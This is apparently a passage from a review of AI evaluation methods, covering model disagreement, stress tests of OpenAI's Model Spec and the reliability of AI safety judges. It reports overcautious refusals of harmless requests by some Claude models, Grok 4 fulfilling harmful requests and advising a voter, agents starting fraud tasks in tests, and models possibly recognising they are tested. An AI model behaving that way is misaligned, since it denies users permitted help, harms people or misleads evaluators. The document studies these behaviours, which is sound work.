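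The overall ranking had the same top five as Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on far more human votes. It differed only in the last three places, and the rank correlation was 0.93. For mathematics, the researchers also compared rankings of seven chatbots with the chatbots' accuracy on a full test of grade-school problems. The MAD ranking swapped only the last two chatbots and had a correlation of 0.96. The ranking from random prompts had a correlation of 0.79, but the paper reports only one such ranking, so the lower correlation could be due to chance.

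*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The ranking took 450 comparisons, instead of the 10,000 needed to compare every pair of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 made the comparisons, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The ranking stayed nearly the same over five runs with different prompts, while rankings from randomly selected comparisons varied much more.

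A stable ranking can still be wrong for ordinary cases. A model might lose most of the extreme disagreements but win most of the milder ones, which could be far more common. Luo and colleagues' ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, an established test. The lowest-ranked model agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its selected comparisons, but it wouldn't necessarily be wrong three times in four in normal use. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that MAD gives no absolute measure of performance.

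Cases that are good for ranking may be imperfect training data. When Luo and colleagues trained one reward model further on 4,500 selected comparisons, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599, but its safety score fell from 0.780 to 0.764.

### Finding the best model with few labels

An evaluator who only needs the best model can stop before ranking the rest. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents Model Selector, a method for finding the best model. It builds on earlier work such as *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020), which handles cases that arrive one at a time.

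Model Selector starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It then requests the label that it expects to reduce the uncertainty most. If the best model is assumed to be wrong with probability ε, each new label changes the probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − ε) if the model was right, or × ε if it was wrong

Suppose there are three models and ε is 0.4. If the first label shows that two models were right and one was wrong, their probabilities change from a third each to 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. If all the models agree on a case, its label would multiply every probability by the same number and change nothing, so there is no reason to request it. The program sets ε without labels, by treating the models' votes as the correct answers and finding the value that works best. When the budget runs out, it chooses the model with the highest accuracy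 on the labelled cases.

The researchers tested Model Selector on 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in total. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to identify the best model. It also usually needed fewer labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, but it needed more on three collections. The worst result was 24% more labels on Drift, a data set where the models' training data differed greatly from the test data. The paper describes random sampling as the strongest existing approach in such conditions.

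Random sampling also does well when more examples can be labeled. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied methods that use earlier models' results to choose a small set of questions to replace a large test. With ten questions, none of the methods could correctly rank two models at least 80% of the time when their accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, differed by 3.5 percentage points. Separating similar models often took 250 questions, and by then random selection was competitive.

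A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but any one sample can be unrepresentative by chance. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that this matters when evaluators reuse the same small set of questions for many models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that random selection often works well but is unstable. The evidence favours targeted selection when evaluators can afford only a few dozen labels and the models differ clearly. With a few hundred labels, a random sample may rank the models about as well, and it also measures each model's accuracy.

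### Finding failures

Software engineers use disagreement to find bugs. In *differential testing*, which William McKeeman described in a 1998 paper, they run the same input through several programs that should give the same result. For example, two compilers should turn the same valid source code into programs that behave identically. If they don't, at least one compiler probably has a bug. Engineers can generate huge numbers of inputs automatically and investigate only the few that produce different results.

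Wang and colleagues link MAD to this technique. The photographs they selected revealed several faults in the classifiers. Some classifiers relied on the surroundings and confidently named a related object that wasn't there, such as a snorkel in an underwater scene. Luo and colleagues found through their comparisons that some reward models scored short answers higher even when the question needed a detailed explanation.

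With chatbots, an evaluator can compare refusals instead of exact wording. Running the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts could reveal requests that the new version has started or stopped refusing. Someone still has to decide which behaviour is right, and sometimes the fault is in the rules the models are supposed to follow.

The search efficiently finds errors that only one judge makes. One judge is wrong on each of the 250 transcripts in the disagreement set, while 250 random transcripts would include only about eight on which either judge was wrong. But the search misses errors that the judges share, and there can be many of these. Wang and colleagues mention a collection of 7,500 photographs that other researchers chose because the images fool classifiers. Two of the classifiers in the MAD study gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of them (42%). An evaluator still needs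 planted cases and a sample of the agreement set to find such errors.

The table summarizes how to choose cases for each aim. Scores on cases chosen for being contentious are biased estimates of scores on the whole pool.

| Aim | Cases to label | Good for | Do not use to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Cases that divide a committee trained on the labels so far, except those that experts can't settle | Training the model | The model's error rate or the pool's harm rate |
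| Ranking models | Varied cases on which each pair of models differs most | Seeing which model does better on strong disagreements | Any model's accuracy, or the size of the gap on ordinary cases |
| Finding failures | Inputs on which models or versions that should behave alike do not | Finding examples of faults to investigate and fix | How common failures are, or that no others exist |

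## Finding flawed behaviour rules by comparing models' answers

A *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The best-known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Developers use these documents to train and test models, so a flaw in the rules can affect every model trained on them. For example, two sensible rules may conflict when applied to the same answer, or a rule may be too vague to settle a case. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

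Models trained on the same clear rules should behave alike, so wide disagreement between them may show where the rules are unclear. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale. They relate it to query by committee, which uses disagreement between models to choose examples to label, but they used disagreement to look for rules to rewrite.

### Forcing a choice between two values

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests that made the two values in each pair conflict. They then added versions of each request in which the user strongly favoured one value. After they removed refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained. About 300,000 of these were distinct enough that models might answer them differently.

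One scenario sets social equity against business effectiveness. An internet company serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered the scenarios. Asking a model to score the answers directly gave unreliable numbers, so the researchers split the job in two. Claude Opus 4 first described a way of answering for each point on the 0-to-6 scale, and a model then matched each real answer to one of these descriptions. The disagreement score is the standard deviation (SD) of the models' scores on whichever value divided them more:

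disagreement = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

Suppose five models score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 on social equity. The mean is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 4, 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 22:

SD = √(22 ÷ 5) = 2.1

If the same models score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 on business effectiveness, the SD for that value is only 0.8. The disagreement score is therefore 2.1, above the study's threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement.

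One odd answer can push the SD over that threshold more easily when there are fewer models. If eleven models have the same score and the twelfth is five points away, the SD is only 1.4, so a single outlier has to be at the opposite end of the scale from the rest. Among five models, an outlier four points away is enough, because it gives an SD of 1.6. High disagreement among all twelve models therefore usually means a real split, but among the five OpenAI models it may come from a single answer.

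At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and answers diverged widely in more than 70,000. Removing near-duplicates left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the OpenAI models.

### What it means when every answer fails

OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed public specification at the time, so the researchers checked only OpenAI's models against their developer's rules. Three judge models read the whole specification and classed each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges classed it as non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios from each group.

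| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which at least one model fails would rise with disagreement even if no model failed more often. Suppose each of the five models fails in 20% of scenarios. At least one would fail in 20% of scenarios if they always gave the same answer, but in 67% if their failures were independent, because each scenario would then give five separate chances to break a rule.

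But variety lowers the all-fail rate. In the same example, all five models would fail in 20% of scenarios if their answers were identical and in 0.03% if their failures were independent. Yet the all-fail rate in the study was 4.6 times as high where the OpenAI models disagreed. Variety can't explain that increase, so the rules must also be harder to follow in these scenarios.

The all-fail rate also varied within the last group, from 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% of those with the most. The 0.7% rate is no higher than the rate for random scenarios, so the increase seems to come from scenarios well above the threshold.

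When models give different answers and all of them fail, the rules may be at fault, because the models have tried several approaches and none has worked. For example, a user might ask for information that is risky but has legitimate uses in research. The specification required models to "assume best intentions" but also restricted dangerous content. A model that helped could break the restriction, and one that refused could fail to assume best intentions. If all five models had refused and failed, a mistake they all learned in training would explain the failure just as well, because they would have tested only one approach.

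Other universal failures came from vaguely worded rules. In their advice about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. Both answers failed the rule about taking an objective point of view, but it isn't clear what an objective answer would be.

Five failed answers don't prove that the rules conflict, because a sixth answer might have complied, so someone still has to read the rules and look for the conflict. In the table, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random scenarios where at least one failed, compared with 6.2% of such scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed. These shares are based on only 11 and 51 universal failures, so the difference could be due to chance. Disagreement was good at finding requests that made some model fail, but it did little to identify which of those requests made every model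 fail.

Models can also disagree when all their answers comply with the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues think the specification lacks detail because it treats more and less helpful answers as equally compliant. However, a developer could have deliberately let the model choose whether to suggest alternatives.

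### When one model stands apart

If nearly all the models give similar answers, the request probably has an answer that most of them can find, so an exception is more likely to reflect something about the model that gave it. Zhang and colleagues called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least four points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models, so up to two other models could give a similar answer.

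Grok 4 had the most outliers, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for opposite reasons. Grok 4 was more likely to fulfil requests that other models treated as harmful, such as one for a shocking comedy routine about suicide. It also told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests. For example, it would not write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's late father, although most of the other models would.

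An outlier can be right. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the rules, which required models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Another model that wrote the essay would have been the outlier and, on the judges' reading, the only one to comply.

Models may also disagree for reasons other than their behaviour rules or training. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often disagreed about biology, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus 4. Opus 4 refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which rewriting the behaviour rules would not have fixed.

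### How the design affects the numbers

Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote free text and could have hedged, but many of the simulated users demanded a one-sided answer.

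Models' disagreements about real conversations can also expose unclear rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had models apply detailed rules for labeling harmful content to WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times. More than 20 of these disagreements involved a rule about slurs that conflicted with an exception for educational material. But in 93% of the cases where the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged too much, often because it reacted to a harmful word and ignored the exceptions. Disagreement with a weak model may therefore reveal little about the rules.

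The failure rates in the stress test also depend heavily on the judges. Their Fleiss' kappa, which discounts chance agreement as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.42, largely because they interpreted the rules differently. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Some of the failed answers may have been acceptable, because an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

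A comparison with OpenAI's own tests shows how much the grading matters. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 mostly everyday prompts, each reviewed by a researcher. GPT-4o failed 28% and o3 failed 20%. Both models were also in the stress test, where the table implies that the five OpenAI models failed at most about 19% of random scenarios on average. The everyday prompts are unlikely to be harder than the stress test's forced conflicts. A more likely reason for the higher failure rates is that OpenAI's grader received a short guide to the rule at issue and passed only answers it scored at least 6 out of 7.

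Removing near-duplicates may have exaggerated the 4.6-fold increase. Among similar scenarios, the procedure favoured those with more disagreement, while the random sample came from the full pool before this step. Since universal failures were more common at higher levels of disagreement, this selection probably raised the 5.1% figure.

The researchers point out that they took the values from conversations with Claude and relied mainly on Claude models to score disagreement. They also don't claim that flawed rules were the only cause of the differences, since the models' training varied in other ways.

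### Flaws that comparing answers would miss

The 4.6-fold increase is an *enrichment*, which means how many times more common something is in a selected subset than in the pool. It doesn't measure *coverage*, the share of all such cases that the subset contains. Coverage also depends on the size of the subset:

coverage = enrichment × share of the pool selected

Suppose the pool has 100,000 scenarios and all five models fail in 1.1% of them, or 1,100. If an evaluator selects the 10,000 scenarios with the most disagreement and all five models fail in 5.1% of those, the selection contains 510 of the universal failures, or 46%. The other 590 are among the 90,000 scenarios not selected, where only about one in 150 is a universal failure. The models agreed in refusing to write the vaccine essay, so theirs is the kind of failure that selecting for disagreement tends to miss.

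Comparing models' answers can also miss a conflict between rules if every model resolves it in the same way. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues avoid this problem in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) by checking the specification's text instead of the models' behaviour. They divided the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same priority level. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for conflicts. For each conflict, it had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing elsewhere in the document resolved the problem.

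The search produced 13 possible conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of these, a developer wants a program to receive only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The model should translate without comment under one rule but point out false premises under another. If every model translated the sentence without comment, comparing their answers would not reveal the conflict. When the researchers asked the same model to find conflicts without requiring it to justify each report, it produced 221 reports, only three of which were valid.

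The method that checks the text looks for conflicts between two rules of equal priority, so it isn't designed to find a single rule that is too vague. Its coverage is unknown too, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the Model Spec.

### Newer models and newer rules

No one appears to have repeated the stress test on newer models, but other studies suggest that models now follow their specifications more closely. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested successive generations of models in long conversations designed to make them break individual rules. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's rules, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the specifications, from better training in general, or from models recognising that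 they were being tested. Guo and Wolfe also found that newer models complied more often, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87% and GPT-4o at 72%. They expected some increase because the specification had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

Some of those changes concern the kinds of problem the stress test found. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version placed the company's most basic rules above all other instructions, where they had previously shared the top level. It also replaced the guidance on refusing with "safe completion", which aims for more helpful answers near safety limits. That is relevant to the self-defence scenario, in which some models refused without offering an alternative. The August 2026 version clarified how to handle false premises but still contained the conflict over the Canberra translation.

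In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. Anthropic now also publishes a detailed specification, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), so researchers could run the stress test on a second set of rules. They would have to interpret the results differently where a specification relies on judgment, because two models could give different answers without either breaking a rule.

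## Reading disagreement between automated safety judges

Two judges can give opposite verdicts on the same transcript for four reasons. One of them may be wrong. A judge may be inconsistent, so that running it again would change the verdict. The judges may apply different standards, as those in the Model Spec stress test did. Or the case may be unclear even to experts. The evaluator needs to know the reason because the remedies differ. For example, an expert's label settles which judge is wrong but doesn't fix a vague rule.

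| Cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A judge is inconsistent | Run the same judge on the same transcript several times | Use its most common verdict and report how often the verdict changes |
| The judges apply different standards | Give both judges the same explicit rule and run them again | Choose a rule, then rejudge the whole pool |
| One judge is wrong | Several experts apply the rule separately and agree | Correct the verdict and look for the same mistake elsewhere |
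| The case is unclear | Several experts apply the rule separately and disagree | Clarify the rule, add missing facts, or report the case as unresolved |

It makes sense to rerun the judges on the same cases before paying experts to label them. Otherwise, a judge may be marked wrong based on an expert's label even though it would have given the right verdict on the next run.

### Judges that change their own verdicts

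Setting a judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, though many evaluators assume it does. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this on open-source safety-evaluation code from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code didn't set a temperature, so the model provider applied its default of 1. Verdicts on borderline items then differed between identical runs up to about half the time, as often as coin tosses would. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem, but verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed. Some newer Claude models no longer offer the setting.

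The effect of temperature depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports variation of 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0. On close calls, the variation was about 40%.

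In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 AI judges choose the safer of two answers, and up to 5.7% of a judge's choices changed between runs. They trace part of this variation to the way providers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the calculations. Such small changes can reverse a verdict only if the judge rates the two answers almost equally, so a changed verdict can be a sign that the case is borderline. Most of the changed verdicts cancelled out, and the share of comparisons that each chatbot won moved by less than one percentage point. Inconsistency therefore matters most when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a model passes a required test.

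Running a judge a few times may not show that its verdict varies. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a transcript 10% of the time, five runs will all match 59% of the time, and 20 runs will all match 12% of the time. A consistent verdict can also be wrong, as Im found with the customer-service judge.

### Judges that apply different standards

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used six judges to assess a chatbot's answers to two groups of requests. One group concerned violence and other overt harms. The other consisted of requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as predicting a credit score. The table shows how well the judges agreed on the English answers.

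| Question and type of request | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? Overt harms | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is the answer safe? Regulated advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the answer a refusal? Overt harms | 95.5% | 0.90 |

An alpha of −0.04 means that the judges agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others by calling most of the answers in the regulated group unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice. One dissenting judge lowers the average a lot because it belongs to five of the 15 pairs.

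To settle this kind of split, someone has to decide whether a chatbot should give financial advice at all, and under what conditions. A finance expert couldn't settle it by studying the answer more closely. Once the decision is made, the evaluator can add it to the judges' instructions and rerun the judges. If the split disappears, the judges had been applying different standards.

Judges also agree more on concrete questions. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested three judges on 64 chatbot answers to simulated users with psychosis. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The judges' majority vote matched the human verdict almost perfectly on whether an answer failed to recommend professional help (0.97), but much less well on whether it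 embellished the user's delusion (0.34). Each figure is imprecise because there were only 64 answers, but the gap is large.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise suggest asking judges whether an answer contains a particular kind of harm rather than which of two answers is safer. But a list of specific questions can miss a harm that nobody thought to include. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It marked a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning.

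### Judges that are wrong

When the rule is explicit and experts agree on how to apply it, a judge that gives a different verdict has made a mistake. A test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found many such mistakes. Two AI agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two judge models and human annotators then marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

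Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both were stricter. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as benign. In another, a judge wrote that the agent had started a harmful task, but the judge still recorded an "outright refusal". An evaluator can find such contradictions by reading the judge's explanation, without knowing the correct label.

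Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. The annotators failed them for partial compliance, but some judges passed them because the harm was incomplete. The exercise's rules counted partial execution as a failure, so these judges were wrong. If the rules had not covered partial execution, the same disagreement would have reflected different standards.

Once the evaluator knows what kind of mistake a judge makes, they should change the instructions and rejudge the whole pool, not just the disputed cases, because two lenient judges will often pass the same half-finished fraud. In the joint exercise, judges had to determine under the original instructions whether each task was malicious, although the evaluators already knew. The French team wrote and tested a version without this step.

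Attacks designed to make chatbots misbehave create a harder problem, because they can produce text unlike anything developers tested the judges on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models to harmful requests. The researchers used five approaches to get these answers, from asking directly to automated methods that reword the request or try many times. They tested four safety judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

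On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the answer. For example, when the researchers simply asked for the harmful content, one judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't make the judges reliable. Another judge's AUROC on the Llama answers, where 0.5 is no better than chance, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

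People labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so these figures don't show how well the judges do on everything a chatbot writes. That selection removed most of the plain refusals, which judges find easy. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that required workable instructions would have been applying a different standard, but the study would have recorded the resulting disagreements as errors.

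A judge's mistakes can reverse a comparison between attacks. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers the attack produces, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge thousands of chances to wrongly flag an answer. In one comparison, an attack of this kind appeared to be the most successful, but it ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

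### Experts who disagree

Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had a 90-minute training session before they rated the 360 mental-health answers on eight five-point scales. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them about their reasons. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another asked whether the answer would encourage the user to seek help, and objected to safe answers that were cold or generic. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't observe.

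The psychiatrists differed most over whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. The psychiatrist who emphasised culture wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. That psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter colleague gave 163 of them a 2.

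Suppose a score of 3 or more counts as a pass, and the evaluator takes a majority vote. On those 163 answers, one psychiatrist votes to pass and another to fail, so the remaining psychiatrist decides every case. The published pass rate would look like the judgment of three experts, but it would reflect one expert's view of what a chatbot must disclose. Replacing that person could change the result completely even if the chatbot answers stayed the same. Averaging has a similar problem, since a 4 and a 2 average to 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave.

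More experts would make the average steadier but would not remove the disagreement. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that when the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, opinions on safety, empathy and correctness were split almost evenly.

The direction of disagreements helps show whether experts are applying different standards or the cases are unclear. If two experts apply the same standard to unclear cases, each should be the stricter one about equally often. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrist who put safety first gave a higher rating than the one who emphasised culture in 52% of comparisons, and a lower rating in 15%. An imbalance like this suggests different standards. The evaluator can then publish a separate result for each standard, or choose one and explain why. Jafari and colleagues recommend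 asking experts to describe their approach before they start rating.

A detailed rubric can prevent some of these conflicts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the VERA-MH rubric on 90 simulated conversations. The rubric covers specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety and agreed unanimously on 74.7% of the 450 items. But all the clinicians worked for the company that developed the rubric, and they received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, so they may have learned a shared standard that other clinicians would reject. When two of them disagreed, most often one had chosen the best rating and the other the most harmful one.

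Some cases stay unclear because the transcript lacks the facts that would decide them. The psychiatrists pointed out that the same answer could help one user and harm another. In the joint exercise, annotators had to decide whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Asking more experts would not settle that case, but adding a sentence to the transcript about what the patient had agreed to might.

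Unclear cases also limit how well any judge can score. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had GPT-4o classify chatbot answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Its kappa with human raters was 0.64, while the raters' kappa with one another was 0.67. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised GPT-4o's kappa only to 0.67. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the disagreements were borderline, but such a small increase is weak evidence.

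### Panels of judges

A *jury* is a panel of judges whose majority vote or average becomes the verdict. It can reduce random variation and cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether juries cancel biases caused by *artifacts*, superficial features of a text that have nothing to do with its safety. In one test, they took an answer, added an apology to the beginning of a copy, and asked judges which version was safer. The harmful content was identical, so the correct response was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time.

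In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding an apology to one chatbot's answers changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers shifted the results by up to 29 points. The most robust jury combined Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus. Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by about as much, and most artifacts hardly affected Command R Plus.

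This jury was much less sensitive to artifacts than individual judges generally were, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Apologies probably did so because two of its three members, a majority, strongly preferred them. The jury agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge. All the judges were models released by mid-2024, so these biases may be larger or smaller in current models.

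Several newer studies found that juries were no more accurate than the best single judge. In Reese and colleagues' test, the jury's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.74, while Gemini alone scored 0.75. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the best single judge with juries that used the median score, and no jury was clearly better on any of the seven sets of ratings. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging their judges' scores didn't produce a clear match with human ratings.

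Shared errors are one reason, as Kohli found with nine judges. But a jury can lose to its best member even when all the errors are independent. Suppose one judge is 90% accurate and two are 70% accurate. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.868

The jury is only 86.8% accurate because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one, Gemini. Using the jury is still safer than choosing a judge at random, since Reese and colleagues' three judges had an average kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the jury. An evaluator without labels wouldn't have known to choose Gemini.

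An evaluator who uses a jury should keep the individual votes. A 2–1 verdict may come from random variation, a mistake or a difference of standards, and the majority verdict alone doesn't show which.

### Keeping only the cases that judges can handle

Another response is to remove the behaviours that judges assess poorly. Schwinn and colleagues built a benchmark called ReliableBench from the 41 behaviours that the four judges in their study assessed most accurately. The judges' average accuracy was 70% on these behaviours, compared with 57% on the full set (the paper also gives 53%).

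ReliableBench selects behaviours by how accurately judges match human labels. This is better than selecting by agreement between judges, because the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on several behaviours, which selection by agreement would have kept. Restricting the benchmark helps because judge errors can be larger than the real differences between models or attacks. If a new defence lowers the score on ReliableBench, the improvement is less likely to come from the judge's mistakes.

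However, the score then covers fewer harms. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests for the 41 selected behaviours and 20% of requests for the other 59. Across all 100, the rate is about 14%, but the restricted benchmark gives 5%. The omitted behaviours may also be the ones that most need attention, since judges tend to recognise subtle propaganda less reliably than explicit violence. A developer who trained models to do well on the restricted benchmark could miss a growing problem in the omitted behaviours.

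The 70% accuracy figure is probably also optimistic. Some behaviours will have made the list partly because the judges happened to do well on the sampled answers, and accuracy on those behaviours would tend to fall with new answers. The selection also depends on four particular judges, so a better judge might make some of the excluded behaviours usable.

A better arrangement is to have judges score the behaviours they can handle and people score a sample of the others, with a separate result for each group. The difficult cases are also useful for testing judges. Schwinn and colleagues collected 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, and released them as JudgeStressTest. The judges tended to be wrong on the same answers. One judge, for example, was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong.

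### What to publish beside a safety score

A safety score is more informative if readers can see how much it depends on the choice of judge, on chance and on human decisions. Bentley and colleagues provide figures for all three.

| What to publish | Figures for VERA-MH |
|---|---|
| Agreement between each pair of judges | Alpha of 0.73 to 0.87 for the six pairs of judges |
| Consistency of each judge over repeated runs | Alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs |
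| Share of cases that needed adjudication | Clinicians split 2–1 on 25.1% of items, and a psychologist's rating settled one three-way split |

Evaluation reports should give pairwise agreement separately for each criterion, both as a raw percentage and corrected for chance. A single average for Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judges would have hidden the difference in agreement between overt harms and financial advice. The raw percentage is useful because the corrected figure can be very low when almost every verdict is the same.

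Knowing how consistent each judge is across repeated runs helps readers interpret the pairwise figures. The VERA-MH judges agreed with themselves much more closely than with one another, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between them. Running one judge repeatedly can't replace comparing it with others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* examined 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve held up in every run of the main judge, but only eight held up with every judge. Tamba recommends publishing measures of judge disagreement alongside safety scores. Evaluators should also name the exact judge models and report their settings and the number of runs.

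Missed harm needs its own measure alongside these figures. All four VERA-MH judges agreed well with the clinicians overall (alpha of 0.77 to 0.82), but they missed 15% to 23% of the ratings in which the clinicians saw potentially serious harm.

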